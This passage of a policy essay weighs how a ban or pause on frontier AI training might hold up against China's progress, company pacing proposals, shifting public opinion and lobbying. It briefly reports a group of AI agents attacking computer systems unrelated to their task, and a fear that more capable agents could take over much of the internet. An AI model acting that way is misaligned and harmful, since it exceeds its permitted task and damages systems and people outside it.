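China is a harder case. Supporters of restraint answer that the United States can slow China's progress by limiting its supply of chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to leave time for reasonable precautions, and supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls. But the government has relaxed its controls before, and smugglers have got around them.

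How much China would gain from an American pause also depends on how its companies make progress. If they rely mainly on copying American models, they might slow down once they had caught up. But they would still be free to continue, and nobody knows how long it would take them to build something dangerous. An American ban could reasonably come before a treaty if it made one more likely, but ITIF's objection would grow stronger the longer no other country joined the ban.

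### The companies' own proposals

Some of the companies with the most to gain from frontier training have asked for limits on it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He was newly alarmed because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

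Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products.

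In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

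Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that fears its competitors would do the same, accepting a short delay on its own and a longer one if everyone else had to wait too.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, adding roughly $130 billion to its value. They may have risen for other reasons, since the price had moved at least as much in the previous few days.

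OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

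Both companies oppose a complete stop. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposals are evidence that companies would accept some delay if their competitors did too, but not that either company would obey a ban lasting decades.

Critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares. A limit on progress can also protect a leading company from competitors that are catching up. That doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write it.

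The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. In September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

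### Would public support last?

Many Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement that year calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

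Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way. Fewer people would probably say they supported a ban if it delayed a cancer treatment by five years. Many Americans also voted for Prohibition and went on drinking, so majority support for a ban does not mean that demand for the banned thing is low.

The benefits lost to a ban would become easier to see over time. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, patients' families would be powerful opponents of a ban. But if the ban prevented a catastrophe, its supporters could not identify the people it had saved.

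The treaty's exception for medical software would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because researchers could always argue that a larger general model would find the cure sooner.

A recession could also weaken support for a ban, as the Depression did for Prohibition. Opponents would promise that new data centres would bring jobs and tax revenue, and Anthropic's public sale of shares gave many more people a financial stake in its growth. A serious accident would strengthen support. Public opinion could change quickly in either direction, which makes it a poor basis for a ban meant to last for decades.

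### Lobbying instead of bribery

Companies may be able to get the rules changed without bribing anyone. A bribed inspector protects one site and may go to prison. If Congress raised the compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, every company could legally and openly carry out larger training runs. A company with $68 billion in annual revenue could spend 1% of it, or $680 million a year, on lobbying and political campaigns.

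AI money already plays a large part in American elections. In 2025 Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. But opponents can see much of the companies' lobbying and respond to it, and public anger about AI may count for more than money in some elections. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions.

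Companies would find it easier to win exemptions than to change the threshold. A company could ask to exclude medical research, then defence, then any model that had passed a certain test. Each request might be sensible, but inspectors would have to check more claims about what a large training run was for. Bootleggers similarly exploited Prohibition's exemptions for medicine and industry.

The draft treaty's double veto makes inspections easy to block, but it would also make the threshold hard to loosen. An American law would lack that protection. Congress could raise the threshold in a budget bill, or keep it and stop paying for enough inspectors to enforce it.
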